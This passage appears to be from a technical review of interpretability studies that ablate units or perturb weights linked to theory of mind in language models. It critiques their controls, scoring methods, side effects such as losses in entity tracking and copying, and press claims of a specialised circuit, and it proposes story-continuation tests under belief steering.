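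### Specialised units in four of ten models

AlKhamissi and colleagues tested ten instruction-tuned models with up to 13 billion parameters on ToMi, the benchmark of short stories about moved objects, and found units specialised for theory of mind in four. The first four rows below show those models, and the other two show why the random control is necessary. All numbers are percentages of correct answers.

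| Model | False belief: intact | Selected units removed | Random units removed | True belief: intact | Selected units removed | Random units removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.0 | 64.5 | 76.6 | 75.3 | 75.3 | 68.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 79.2 | 64.1 | 69.6 | 65.8 | 62.0 | 68.5 |
| Llama-2-13B | 63.6 | 49.4 | 59.9 | 68.4 | 69.9 | 58.0 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 78.8 | 62.8 | 72.9 | 65.6 | 66.1 | 63.6 |
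| Phi-3.5-mini | 50.7 | 17.8 | 17.8 | 86.4 | 98.5 | 96.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81.8 | 77.1 | 46.9 | 59.4 | 56.6 | 60.1 |

In the first four models, removing the selected units lowered false-belief accuracy by 14 to 16 points and barely changed true-belief accuracy. This difference may not be specific to reasoning about beliefs. A bias toward answering with the object's current location would produce a similar pattern, because that answer is wrong in false-belief stories and right in true-belief stories. Phi-3.5-mini developed such a bias after losing any 1% of its units, selected or random, and gave the current location almost every time.

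The two models differed on d′, which measures how well a model tells the two kinds of story apart, regardless of any preference for one answer. In Mistral-7B, d′ fell from 1.22 to 0.66 when the researchers removed the selected units and to 0.99 when they removed random ones, so the selected units seem to contribute to telling the stories apart. In Llama-2-13B, d′ fell from 0.83 to 0.51 when they removed the selected units and to 0.45 when they removed random ones. The selected units stand out in that model only because removing them changed which answer it preferred.

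Averaged over all ten models, removing the selected units lowered false-belief accuracy by 10.8 points and removing random units lowered it by 7.9, so the effect specific to the selected units was only about 3 points. In some models, removing random units did more harm than removing the selected ones, and in Qwen2.5-3B it did far more.

Removing more units increased the differences between models. With 2% of units removed, Mistral-7B's false-belief accuracy fell to 40% and its true-belief accuracy rose to 72%, while Qwen2.5-3B's false-belief accuracy rose to 87% and its true-belief accuracy fell to 37%. The units were selected using the same 20 stories for both models, but removing them pushed Mistral-7B towards answering with the current location and Qwen2.5-3B towards the old one.

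AlKhamissi and colleagues used only ToMi to test the effects of removing these units. They did not ask the edited models where the objects were or test them on grammar, so the only evidence about side effects comes from the true-belief controls.

### Photograph units and arithmetic units as controls

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same 20 stories and more controls in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025). They studied 16 models with 3 to 90 billion parameters: 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, which also process images. The theory-of-mind results come only from the language models, because they tested the vision-language models only on visual benchmarks.

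They used false-belief questions from ToMi, OpenToM (which has longer and more natural stories) and FANToM (conversations that characters join and leave). Removing the top 1% of units did not lower accuracy significantly more than removing random units on any of these benchmarks. It also lowered accuracy no more than removing the "bottom" 1%, which the researchers describe as the units least involved in the task.

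That description does not fit how they chose the bottom units, which are those with the lowest signed t-values, including the most negative. A unit with a strongly negative t is reliably more active for photograph stories, whereas an indifferent unit has a t near zero. A unit can carry as much information about belief by becoming less active as by becoming more active. Harm from removing the bottom units is therefore less surprising than it seems, and it does not show that the localizer failed to find relevant units. The comparison with random units, which they drew 15 times for each model, does not have this problem.

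Their other control is more informative about specificity. They selected units with a localizer for the multiple-demand network, a set of brain regions that respond more to difficult tasks of many kinds. The localizer compares 100 sums of numbers between 100 and 200 with 100 sums of numbers between 1 and 20. Removing the units it selected lowered scores on all three theory-of-mind benchmarks more than removing the units selected using belief stories.

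The arithmetic units may do something that every task needs, such as following instructions or selecting an answer letter, so this result doesn't imply that the models use arithmetic to work out beliefs. The arithmetic localizer also had ten times as many stimuli in each set, so its ranking was probably less noisy. Still, the result shows that a drop in theory-of-mind scores is weak evidence that the removed units have anything to do with minds. Jamaa and colleagues don't report the reverse test, which would show whether removing the belief units also lowers mathematics scores.

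### Four larger sets of stories

If ten stories per set are too few, a larger set should give clearer results. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, used GPT-5 to write 1,400 new items, 100 for each of 14 conditions, based on materials from brain imaging studies. They grouped the conditions into four suites:

| Suite | Conditions that require theory of mind | Control conditions |
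|---|---|---|
| LatentBeliefs | false beliefs; desires | outdated photographs or documents; descriptions of people; descriptions of other things; mechanical causes |
| CommunicativeIntent | lies; irony | literal remarks; meaningless remarks |
| GameBeliefs | what a player in a money game believes or intends | how much money the player ends up with |
| MoralIntent | knowingly causing harm to someone else | accidentally harming oneself |

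GameBeliefs has the closest match between the two sets, because the items in each pair share the whole story and differ only in the question and its answers. In one story, Nora means to offer Ben half of 20 euros, but a glitch turns the offer into 1 euro, and Ben rejects it. One question is what Ben believes about Nora, and the other is how much money he has now.

From these suites, the researchers built eight localizers. Five of them use a simple t-test between all the theory-of-mind items and all the controls, one for each suite and one for everything combined. The other three are "conjunctive": one for LatentBeliefs, one for CommunicativeIntent and one for both together. They score a unit by its lowest t-value over all pairs of conditions:

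m_i = min over j, k of t_i(target condition j, control condition k)

LatentBeliefs has two target conditions and four controls, so a unit needs a high t-value in all eight comparisons. This excludes, for example, units that respond only because the text mentions a person, since they would also respond to descriptions of people.

The researchers also selected units differently from the earlier studies. They recorded activations at the last token before the answer, kept only units with a statistically significant difference, and removed at most 1% of all units. For the control, they removed the same number of units, choosing those with t-values closest to zero. They did this in 20 models and tested each on 19 to 24 datasets about theory of mind or pragmatic reasoning (working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words). As a baseline for general language ability, they used BLiMP, which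 tests grammar with pairs of sentences, and SNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another.

### Six predictions and their estimates

Tsvilodub and colleagues tested six predictions with a regression across all models and localizers. They counted an effect as credible if its 95% interval excluded zero. Positive numbers are drops in performance, or differences between drops.

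| Prediction about removing the selected units | Estimate | 95% interval | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory-of-mind scores fall | 0.25 | 0.14 to 0.35 | yes |
| They fall more than with control units | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.11 | yes |
| Pragmatic scores fall | 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.39 | yes |
| They fall more than with control units | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.12 | yes |
| Grammar and inference scores do not fall | 0.13 | −0.10 to 0.35 | no credible fall |
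| Pragmatic scores fall more than grammar and inference scores | 0.17 | −0.07 to 0.41 | no |

These are regression coefficients, not percentage points. On the usual log-odds scale, starting from 60% accuracy, a drop of 0.25 is about 6 points and a drop of 0.06 is about 1.5 points. Removing the control units must have lowered theory-of-mind scores by about 0.19, three quarters as much as removing the selected units. Most of the harm therefore came from removing that many units, regardless of which ones.

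The interval for grammar and inference includes zero, but it also includes a drop larger than the 0.25 for theory of mind. This baseline consists of only two datasets, so its estimate is much less precise. Tsvilodub and colleagues call the evidence for a stronger effect on pragmatics than on general language "mild".

The averages also hide large differences between the localizers. An asterisk marks effects whose interval excludes zero:

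| Localizer | Theory of mind: drop | Theory of mind: beyond control | Pragmatics: beyond control | Grammar and inference: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GameBeliefs | 0.59* | 0.49* | 0.50* | 0.36* |
| LatentBeliefs, simple | 0.34* | 0.27* | 0.22* | 0.20 |
| LatentBeliefs, conjunctive | 0.26* | 0.14 (borderline) | 0.15* | 0.18 |
| All suites | 0.22* | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| MoralIntent | 0.19* | −0.11 | −0.08 | 0.08 |
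| CommunicativeIntent, simple | 0.14* | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.03 |
| LatentBeliefs and CommunicativeIntent, conjunctive | 0.14* | −0.04 | −0.10 | 0.04 |
| CommunicativeIntent, conjunctive | 0.08 | −0.12 | −0.13* | 0.03 |

Only GameBeliefs and the two LatentBeliefs localizers had a larger effect on theory of mind than their controls. The overall estimate of 0.06 is close to the plain average of this column, which would fall to about 0.01 without GameBeliefs. GameBeliefs is also the only localizer whose units credibly affected grammar and inference when removed.

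The first and last columns have nearly the same order. The more a localizer's units mattered for theory of mind, the more they seem to have mattered for general language. No single comparison settles this, and the eight localizers are not independent, since they share stories and the researchers tested them on the same models. But one would expect this pattern if some sets of units were more important to the models as a whole. Comparing them with the control units on grammar and inference would help, but the six predictions involve comparing those scores only with the intact model's.

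In a cross-validation test, MoralIntent's units were among the most reliable at distinguishing new moral questions from new control questions, yet removing them did less harm than removing the control units. One possible reason is that the moral questions offer the answers "permissible" and "forbidden", while the control questions offer "a good idea" and "a bad idea". At the last token before the answer, a unit could separate the two sets by helping to predict the answer's wording. CommunicativeIntent may have a similar weakness, because every item asks whether a remark was literal, deceitful, ironic or meaningless, and its units were concentrated in the last layers.

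### Why the studies disagree

The three ablation studies seem to give three different answers: specialised units in some models, no specialised units, and specialised units on average. Their methods differ in several ways that could matter:

| | AlKhamissi et al. | Jamaa et al. | Tsvilodub et al. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items per condition | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Recorded activation | average over tokens | average over tokens | last token |
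| Selected units | highest t | highest t | largest t in either direction |
| Control units | random, 3 draws | random, 15 draws; lowest t | t closest to zero |
| Scoring | likelihood of each answer | generated letter | likelihood of each answer |
| Models tested on theory of mind | 10 | 11 | 20 |

More items make the ranking of units less noisy. If many of the top units in the two smaller studies ranked highly by chance, removing them would have been much like removing random units. This would explain a weak effect, but not why larger sets such as MoralIntent also failed.

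The choice of control units can make the effect of removing the selected units look larger or smaller. Tsvilodub and colleagues ranked units by the absolute value of t, so their selection could include units that are much less active for belief stories. Jamaa and colleagues put units of this kind in their bottom control, so the same unit could count as part of the theory-of-mind network in one study and as a control in the other. Units with a t near zero are a better control in this respect, but they may lie in different layers or have smaller typical activations than the selected units, so removing them could do less harm for reasons unrelated to belief. Random units from the same layers with similar average activations would be a closer match.

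The scoring method matters because removing units can damage a model's ability to answer at all. Jamaa and colleagues had each model generate a letter, so an edited model that writes anything else is marked wrong. If every ablation causes such failures, they can hide a smaller difference between the effects of removing selected and random units. Comparing the likelihoods of the given answers always yields a choice, even from a model that can no longer write a sensible reply. This makes it easier to detect a change in which answer the model ranks as more likely, but it can hide a loss of coherence. Scoring the same edited models both ways would show how much of the disagreement comes from the scoring method.

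The studies also used different models. Jamaa and colleagues tested only one of the four models in which AlKhamissi and colleagues had found an effect, Llama-3.1-8B. They also tested Phi-3.5-mini and two Qwen models that had shown no effect in the earlier study.

The results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. The effect averaged 3 points in ten models, was not significant in eleven, and was about 1.5 points in a regression with 20 models and many datasets. These findings are all compatible with a small average effect that varies greatly between models. Jamaa and colleagues would probably have missed an effect of that size with 11 models.

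### Entity tracking as a side-effect test

Even a reliable effect on theory-of-mind scores would not show what the units do, so Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested 13 of their models on analogical reasoning and entity tracking. The analogical reasoning tasks included completing "clothing is to jacket as bird is to..." and deciding which of two stories is more like a third. In the entity-tracking task, the model reads a description of several boxes and chooses the correct contents of one of them. The description involves no beliefs, so an edit that affects only the beliefs a model attributes to others should not change the answer.

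For most localizers, including GameBeliefs and both versions of LatentBeliefs, removing the selected units affected entity tracking more than any other ability tested. In the main text, the researchers describe this effect as similar to the effects on theory of mind and pragmatics. Analogical reasoning declined less with GameBeliefs and changed in a different way with the conjunctive CommunicativeIntent localizer. The researchers plot these effects but give no regression estimates, so it is unclear how precise the effects are or how much more entity tracking was affected by removing the selected units than by removing the control units.

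The finding still changes how to interpret the grammar scores. BLiMP tests whether a model can identify the grammatical sentence in a pair, and SNLI involves only two sentences at a time. Neither requires a model to keep track of several objects across a text, so a model could lose much of its ability to follow a story and still do well on both. The general benchmarks in the steering experiments have the same weakness.

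Losing entity tracking could itself make the model do worse on belief questions, since a model that can't keep track of the sandwich can't work out where Sally thinks it is. We can't tell from the theory-of-mind scores alone whether the drop has this cause or comes from damage to a representation of her belief.

The stories in the localizer may have contributed. In one false-belief story from LatentBeliefs, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl and Mia moves them to a drawer. The control examples it prints are about an outdated bus schedule, a woman's raincoat, a bottle that shattered in a freezer, and penguins, and none requires the reader to follow an object from one place to another. Some of the selected units might therefore track objects. This explanation works less well for the conjunctive version, which also requires units to respond to stories about desires, and it fails for GameBeliefs,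 where both sets use the same stories.

### Shared mechanisms for social reasoning

Tsvilodub and colleagues tested whether language models use the same mechanisms for theory of mind and pragmatic reasoning (functional integration) or separate ones (functional specialization). They were not looking for units that serve only beliefs. In the human brain, the two abilities seem to share some regions. Training might favour sharing in models too, since reusing one mechanism is more efficient than learning two.

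A drop in both scores is the predicted result here, and other evidence supports the same prediction. Across 48 unedited models, accuracy on theory of mind and accuracy on pragmatics correlated at 0.68. After the researchers controlled for model size and type, theory-of-mind accuracy also predicted pragmatic accuracy better than accuracy on grammar and inference did. This is suggestive, but a general ability to handle difficult questions could produce the same correlation.

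The effect on entity tracking is compatible with functional integration. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that theory of mind and pragmatics may share mechanisms for entity tracking as well as social ones. Their pragmatic tests include metaphors, irony and hints, where an object's location rarely matters, so a loss of object tracking alone would not obviously explain why models got worse at them. A shared mechanism for representing the situation in a text, including who is there and what has happened, could explain the losses in theory of mind, pragmatics and entity tracking. The weaker effect on analogies counts against the simpler explanation that the edit harmed every demanding task, unless the models were already close to guessing on those.

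Functional integration, however, counts against treating this kind of ablation as an edit to beliefs. If only Sally's belief changes, the model should still correctly identify an ironic remark and the contents of a box. The theory-of-mind score also covers much more than belief, including datasets about emotions, social relations and people's motives, so even the on-target effect is not specific to beliefs.

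These broad datasets could help identify what the removed units contribute. Social IQa, for example, has questions about why people do things and how others will react, usually without any object changing place. If removing the LatentBeliefs units lowered scores on Social IQa as much as on ToMi, a loss of object tracking would be unlikely to explain both drops. If scores fell only on stories in which something moves, a loss of object tracking would be the better explanation.

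Some of the removed units may also help the model reason about beliefs while others help it track objects, since even 1% of a model's units can be more than a thousand. The simple and conjunctive versions of LatentBeliefs shared about half of their units, and their effects did not differ credibly, which led Tsvilodub and colleagues to suggest that only part of each set matters. Removing smaller groups of units from the set, and testing the model on ToMi and the boxes after each removal, would show whether any group affects performance on one without affecting the other.

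## Perturbing the weights most sensitive to theory-of-mind tasks

Researchers can also search a model's individual weights for the ones that matter most for theory-of-mind questions. In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that changing about 0.001% of a model's weights could sharply lower its theory-of-mind scores. In the preprint (later published in *npj Artificial Intelligence*), the edited models also became worse at copying text, and in most of them scores fell more on true-belief controls than on false-belief stories. These results suggest that the edits damaged something more general than the small, specialised circuit for social reasoning described in press accounts.

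### How the search selects weights

The test items come in two types. In an "unexpected transfer" story, James puts his keys in a drawer and goes out, and Linda moves them to a key cabinet. In an "unexpected contents" story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn with the label "chocolate" and doesn't look inside. The model has to complete sentences such as "James will look for the keys in the...". The researchers wrote similar items for the search, which has four steps:

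1. For each weight θ_j, they calculate how sensitive the model's loss on the theory-of-mind items is to that weight.
2. In each weight matrix, they select the share κ of weights with the highest sensitivity.
3. They repeat the calculation on ordinary web text and drop every selected weight that also ranks among the most sensitive there.
4. They replace the remaining selected weights with the average of the other weights in the same matrix.

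The sensitivity in the first step is the average squared gradient:

s_j = (1/n) Σ_i (∂ℓ_i/∂θ_j)²

Here ℓ_i is the loss on item i, which is large when the model gives the right final word a low probability. The values s_j approximate the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. In a fully trained model, changing weight j by a small amount δ raises the loss by roughly ½ s_j δ². Without the third step, the edit also made the models much worse at predicting ordinary text.

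Unlike the localizers, this search does not contrast beliefs with anything similar. The items in its first step include true-belief controls and, for each story, a sentence about reality, such as "The keys will be taken out of the...". The search also measures loss at only the final word of each item, but at every word of the web text. Weights that help a model retrieve a detail from a short story could therefore remain after the subtraction, whether or not the detail is someone's belief.

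### Losses in copying and general knowledge

In Llama-3-8B, the edit changed at most 0.003% of the weights, or about 200,000. Average accuracy on the theory-of-mind items fell from 61.69% to 49.00%. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 6.14 to 7.46. Changing the same number of randomly chosen weights had almost no effect on either. Wu and colleagues tested 14 models that encode word positions in the same way. Average accuracy fell by 6 to 23 points in 13 of them and barely changed in the other, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

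They also asked the models to repeat passages of 2 to 100 tokens word for word. Most edited models did worse, especially on longer passages. Copying a passage requires no reasoning about beliefs, so this is an off-target effect. The score is the share of the passage's tokens that appear anywhere in the output, so a model that turned "Linda told James" into "James told Linda" would get full marks. The researchers describe the task as a test of "contextual localization", but the lower scores show only that the edited models left out words, not whether they also lost track of the order.

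Scores on MMLU, a benchmark of knowledge in many subjects, fell in most models too. They fell more on moral scenarios and logical fallacies than on global facts and high school mathematics. Wu and colleagues see this as further evidence of a link to theory of mind, since moral questions involve emotions and judgment. However, logical fallacies have little to do with anyone's mind. Questions about moral scenarios and fallacies also require closer reading than questions about global facts, which mostly require recall from training.

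### Control stories that fell further than false-belief stories

Wu and colleagues report an average over eight kinds of story, six of which are true-belief controls. The results look different when the kinds are separated. The last column below shows the average change across the 14 models, rounded to whole percentage points.

| Story | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 14 models |
|---|---|---|---|
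| **Contents:** false belief | 66.0 → 32.0 | 87.5 → 96.0 | −7 |
| The label is correct | 83.5 → 82.5 | 74.0 → 63.5 | −11 |
| Someone tells the character the truth | 94.5 → 81.5 | 89.5 → 66.5 | −18 |
| The character looks inside | 42.0 → 50.0 | 41.0 → 17.0 | −15 |
| **Transfer:** false belief | 48.0 → 20.0 | 68.0 → 64.0 | −10 |
| Nobody moves the object | 63.0 → 50.5 | 60.5 → 60.5 | −8 |
| Someone tells the character the truth | 73.0 → 50.5 | 47.0 → 23.0 | −18 |
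| The character sees the move | 23.5 → 25.0 | 19.0 → 23.0 | −5 |

If an edit damaged only the ability to attribute false beliefs, scores in the two false-belief rows should fall and the others should stay about the same. A model that can no longer represent Sam's mistake would presumably answer "popcorn", which is correct when Sam has looked inside. Its answers about what the bag really contains should also stay the same. The items already include sentences about reality, but Wu and colleagues do not report separate scores for them.

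Llama-3-8B comes fairly close to this pattern. Its false-belief scores fell by about half, while three of the six controls held steady or improved. The other three fell by 12.5 to 22.5 points. A bias towards answering with the real state of the world would not explain those losses, because that answer is correct in all three.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a version of the same model trained to follow instructions, showed almost the reverse. On unexpected contents, the edit raised its false-belief accuracy from 87.5% to 96.0% but lowered its accuracy from 89.5% to 66.5% when someone tells the character what is in the container. The edited model may have relied more on the label and less on the sentence that corrects it, which would help with false beliefs and hurt when the character learns the truth. But accuracy also fell by 10.5 points when the label is correct, which this would not explain, so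 the edit probably also did some general damage.

In 9 of the 14 models, accuracy fell more, on average, on the controls than on the false-belief stories. This may partly reflect differences in starting accuracy. Before the edit, the models got 33% of the false-belief transfer stories right, compared with 66% of those in which someone tells the character the truth. The edit reduced these scores by similar proportions, 31% and 28% respectively.

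The stories in which nobody moves the object are particularly informative because a model can answer correctly without considering anyone's knowledge. In the example that Wu and colleagues print, Linda finds the keys in the drawer and leaves them there, and the story mentions no other place for them. The edit still lowered accuracy on these stories by about 8 points on average, nearly as much as it did on the two kinds of false-belief story together (about 9 points).

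### Rotary encoding and attention to the first token

Wu and colleagues explain the damage by the way these models represent word order. Rotary position encoding (RoPE) acts on the queries and keys that attention heads match against each other. It divides each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle that grows with the token's position:

angle = p × b^(−2m/d)

Here p is the position, m is the index of the pair, d is the size of the query, and b is a constant. After the rotation, how well a query matches a key depends on both the content of the two tokens and the distance between them.

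Different pairs rotate at very different speeds. In Llama-3.1-8B, where b = 500,000 and d = 128, the first pair turns by 57 degrees per token and pair 40 by about 0.016 degrees. In trained models, the slow pairs tend to have the largest values, and Wu and colleagues call their speeds "dominant frequencies". The sensitive weights are concentrated around these pairs. In the second layer of Llama-3-8B, for instance, both the largest values and the sensitive weights are around pairs 39 and 40.

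The researchers then traced the effect to the first token of the text. Many heads place much of their attention on this token, called an attention sink, apparently because a head has to distribute all its attention even when no token is relevant. At positions where the edit had shifted the sink, the average angle between the query and the first token's key grew from 66.5 to 69.2 degrees, so the two matched less well and attention moved to other tokens, including commas. In layer 10, more than 30% of the sinks shifted, although Wu and colleagues counted any change in attention above 0.01 as a shift.

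The link between the sensitive weights and the low-frequency pairs is probably not specific to theory of mind. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) reports that trained models concentrate on low frequencies and that this pattern is stable across prompts. A search using other questions about a text might therefore find many of the same weights.

Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*, edited the largest values in queries and keys directly, without selecting them by any task. They replaced each of these values with an average while the model read the prompt. Llama-3-8B's scores changed as follows:

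| Task | No edit | Largest values replaced | Other values replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical word problems (GSM8K) | 76.9% | 4.0% | 77.4% |
| Whether a film review is positive (IMDB) | 95.4% | 11.0% | 95.4% |
| Finding a short passkey in a text | 100% | 9.0% | 100% |
| Facts about cities | 99.4% | 88.2% | 99.4% |
| Facts about celebrities | 95.0% | 73.0% | 95.5% |

Performance fell much less on factual recall than on tasks that depend on the prompt. False-belief stories also depend on the prompt, so one would expect an edit in this region to lower performance on them even if the region had nothing to do with reasoning about minds. The same distinction could explain why performance on MMLU's global facts held up better than on its moral scenarios.

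It is less certain that the damage comes from losing position information. The slow pairs hardly rotate within a short story, so they may mainly help heads match tokens by content. Wu and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. Rotary encoding changed the average angle between the query and the first token's key by only 0.11 degrees, while the edit changed it by 2.77 degrees. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) found that giving the first token's key the rotation of a random later position did not substantially reduce attention sinks in any of five models. The edit may well disturb attention sinks, but this result makes damage to the encoding of the first token's position a less likely cause.

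In Jamba-1.5-Mini, which has no rotary encoding, the edit raised the average theory-of-mind score from 61.81% to 63.44%, and no mask size lowered it. But unlike the other models, Jamba combines attention with Mamba layers, which process text differently. *Massive Activations in DroPE* describes a closer comparison, using a model retrained to work without rotary encoding. Disrupting the largest query and key values destroyed passkey retrieval in the model with rotary encoding but had no effect on it in the retrained one. This supports the connection with rotary encoding for retrieval in general, but the experiment didn't test reasoning about beliefs.

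### Choosing the most damaging mask

For each model, Wu and colleagues tried values of κ up to 0.005% in steps of 0.0002%, and reported the one that lowered theory-of-mind performance most. This makes the reported drops somewhat too large. The models' answers vary from run to run because the researchers used default sampling settings, so the mask with the lowest of about 25 noisy scores would usually score higher if tested again. Choosing κ on one half of the stories and measuring the drop on the other half would avoid the problem. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the large drops, though, since random masks at the same values of κ had almost no effect.

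The selection favours masks that cause broad damage, which is a larger problem for specificity. Because three quarters of the average comes from control stories, a mask that lowered both false-belief scores by 30 points and left the controls unchanged would lower the average by only 7.5 points. A mask that lowered all eight scores by 10 points would rank higher. A more specific edit may therefore exist among the masks that Wu and colleagues tried but did not report in detail. To find it, they could choose the mask with the largest difference between the drop in false-belief scores and the drop in control scores, then test it on new stories.

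### Why nearly constant perplexity is a weak check

Wu and colleagues interpret the small changes in perplexity as a sign that the edit leaves general language ability mostly intact. Perplexity is calculated from the probability that the model gives to each token x_t of a text, given the tokens before it:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ_t log P(x_t | earlier tokens))

The perplexity of Llama-3-8B rose considerably, from 6.14 to 7.46 (21%). That is close to the 7.82 of the intact Llama-3.2-3B, a model less than half as large. In other models, perplexity stayed nearly constant, but it did not reflect clear damage. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it went from 8.30 to 8.25 while accuracy on the six controls fell by an average of 13 points.

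One reason is that perplexity averages over every token, and most tokens can be predicted from nearby words. Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, hid a passphrase in a text of 4,096 tokens and asked models to find it. Setting the 16 slowest-rotating entries to zero in each of 30 retrieval heads lowered OLMo-2-7B's success rate from 100% to 88.5%, while perplexity on ordinary text rose only from 2.17 to 2.19. In Qwen2.5-7B, the same edit lowered the success rate to 31% and raised perplexity by 10%. A model can therefore lose most of its ability to retrieve a detail while its perplexity rises by a smaller percentage than Wu and colleagues measured in Llama-3-8B.

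Research on model compression has found the same weakness. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) found that the correlation between perplexity and accuracy ranged from 0.77 on one benchmark to 0.20 on another. In *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), one compressed model kept much of its ability to classify financial texts but lost most of its ability to answer numerical questions, a difference that a single perplexity value could not show.

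Perplexity was also not an independent check in this experiment, because the third step of the search had already excluded the weights that matter most for predicting ordinary text. The researchers had therefore selected an edit that would keep perplexity low. The copying task and MMLU were not used in the search, and both showed side effects.

### The claim of a specialised circuit

The press accounts gave a stronger interpretation. *Mind Readers* (2025), a press release from Stevens Institute of Technology, the university of two of the researchers, said that language models use "a small, specialized set of internal connections" for social reasoning. Digital Watch's *Language models mimic human belief reasoning* called it a "small, specialised internal circuit". Petrova's *Social reasoning in AI traced to an extremely small set of parameters* (2025) also described the weights as specialised,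 but it reported the losses in copying and general comprehension too. One of the researchers, Denghui Zhang, was closer to the evidence when he said in the press release that models use "built-in patterns for tracking positions and relationships between words" to make social inferences.

The press release also expresses the hope that models could save energy by activating only the weights responsible for a task. The experiment does not support this, because it tested whether the selected weights are necessary, not whether they are sufficient. Wu and colleagues disabled those weights and kept the rest of the model, but did not test the model with only those weights active.

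A tiny set of weights can matter far more than a random set without serving any particular task. The lack of effect from random changes therefore does not establish that the selected weights have a specialised function, though Petrova took it as a sign that they do. *BERT Busters* (2021) reported that disabling fewer than 0.001% of BERT's weights severely damaged its language modelling, while disabling the same number of others had almost no effect. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reported that setting a few weights to zero raised OLMo-7B's perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024.

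The random control may also have been a smaller edit than the one it was meant to match. The selected weights in the query and key matrices were unusually large compared with those selected elsewhere, and replacing a large weight with an average changes a matrix more than replacing a typical one. These selected weights were also concentrated in a few rows or columns, whereas random weights are scattered. A closer control would match the size and arrangement of the changes as well as the number of weights.

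An even better control would use weights selected for a different task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, identified the attention heads and MLP layers that mattered most for each of six tasks, such as addition and science questions, in five models. For most tasks, ablating these components did more harm than ablating random ones. But ablating a task's own components lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than ablating another task's, or 5.4 points with a different selection method. The comparison can detect task-specific components, because when Li and Subramani selected individual neurons, ablating a task's own neurons harmed performance far more than ablating those of other tasks.

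For theory of mind, researchers could run the same Fisher search on stories about moved objects, with questions about the objects but not about anyone's beliefs, and again subtract the weights that matter for web text. If editing the resulting weights lowered false-belief accuracy as much as the original edit did, the original weights would probably help retrieve details from a story. If the new edit lowered accuracy on object questions but left false-belief accuracy much higher than the original edit did, that would be stronger evidence that some of the original weights are specific to belief.

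## Story continuation, time order and coherence under steering

In nearly all of these experiments, the model answers with a letter, a location or a single word. A model that continues a story has to keep using what it has read for several sentences, so an edit could cause errors that a short answer would not reveal. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have steered or ablated a belief direction and then scored story continuations or questions about the order of events. The closest results are the coherence ratings that Li and colleagues collected for dialogue after training a model's weights.

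Researchers know more about steering towards other concepts, such as emotions, topics and social biases. The results for those concepts suggest what to test for, but they are not evidence about belief edits.

### One edit and four continuations

Take a short story in which Sally puts her marble in the box. Anne moves it to the basket while Sally watches, and then goes out to the garden. Sally wants to play with her marble. Without an edit, she should go to the basket. A researcher now steers the model so that Sally believes the marble is in the box. The model could continue in at least four ways:

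| Continuation | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sally opened the box and frowned. It was empty. She went to ask Anne where the marble was. | intended consequence | Sally acts on the new belief, and the marble is still in the basket |
| It had started to rain. Sally hummed a tune and switched on the lamp. | harmless variation | the text is new but contradicts nothing |
| Sally opened the box and took out the marble. Later, Anne moved it to the basket for the first time. | timeline error | Anne has already moved it |
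| Sally opened the box was in the box was in the box was in the box. | loss of coherence | the text stops making sense |

Three of the four begin with "Sally opened the box". A researcher who recorded only where Sally looks would count all three as successes.

The third continuation also puts the marble in the wrong place, but its second sentence suggests that this is because the model has returned to a point in the story before Anne's move. From the first sentence alone, the researcher could not have told whether the model had lost track of the move or had yet to narrate it. It therefore helps to score errors about objects and errors about time separately.

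The second continuation gives no information about what Sally believes, so it is neither a success nor an error. If most continuations are like this, the researcher can end the prompt later, for example with "Sally went to get her marble from the".

Some continuations are harder to classify. Suppose the model writes that Sally remembered putting the marble back in the box after Anne had moved it. Her memory contradicts the story, but it could be a false memory that explains her new belief. The narrator's statements are therefore a safer test of the timeline than a character's thoughts.

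### Which event came first

A change in Sally's belief should not affect the order of events, but two findings suggest that a belief edit might. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, a steered model added remarks such as "(initially)" to its answers. *One Mechanism for Many Mental Spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), a working draft, reports that models use one shared mechanism to separate belief from reality, fiction from fact, and "then" from "now". Editing this mechanism to change a belief could also change what the model says about the past. Separating "then" from "now" is a different task from putting two past events in order, so each needs its own questions.

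A small set of order questions could look like this:

| Story | Text | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, told in order | Sally put the marble in the box. Then Anne moved it to the basket. | Who handled the marble first? | Sally |
| People, told in reverse | Anne moved the marble to the basket. Earlier, Sally had put it in the box. | Who handled the marble first? | Sally |
| No people, told in order | Wind blew a leaf onto the bench. Then rain washed it into the gutter. | Which moved the leaf first, wind or rain? | wind |
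| No people, told in reverse | Rain washed a leaf into the gutter. Earlier, wind had blown it onto the bench. | Which moved the leaf first, wind or rain? | wind |

A belief edit should leave all four answers unchanged. If the model makes new errors only in the reversed stories, the edit probably makes it favour whichever event the text mentions first. New errors in all four stories would suggest that the edit disrupts how the model tracks time order in general. If they appear only in the stories about people, the edit may act on something tied to agents, such as who saw what. The researcher should also ask which event came last, because otherwise a model that always picks the first-mentioned event would get half of the items right.

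The question "What does Sally think happened to the marble last?" belongs in a separate group. If Sally now believes the marble is in the box, she may have forgotten Anne's move, so a changed answer would be reasonable.

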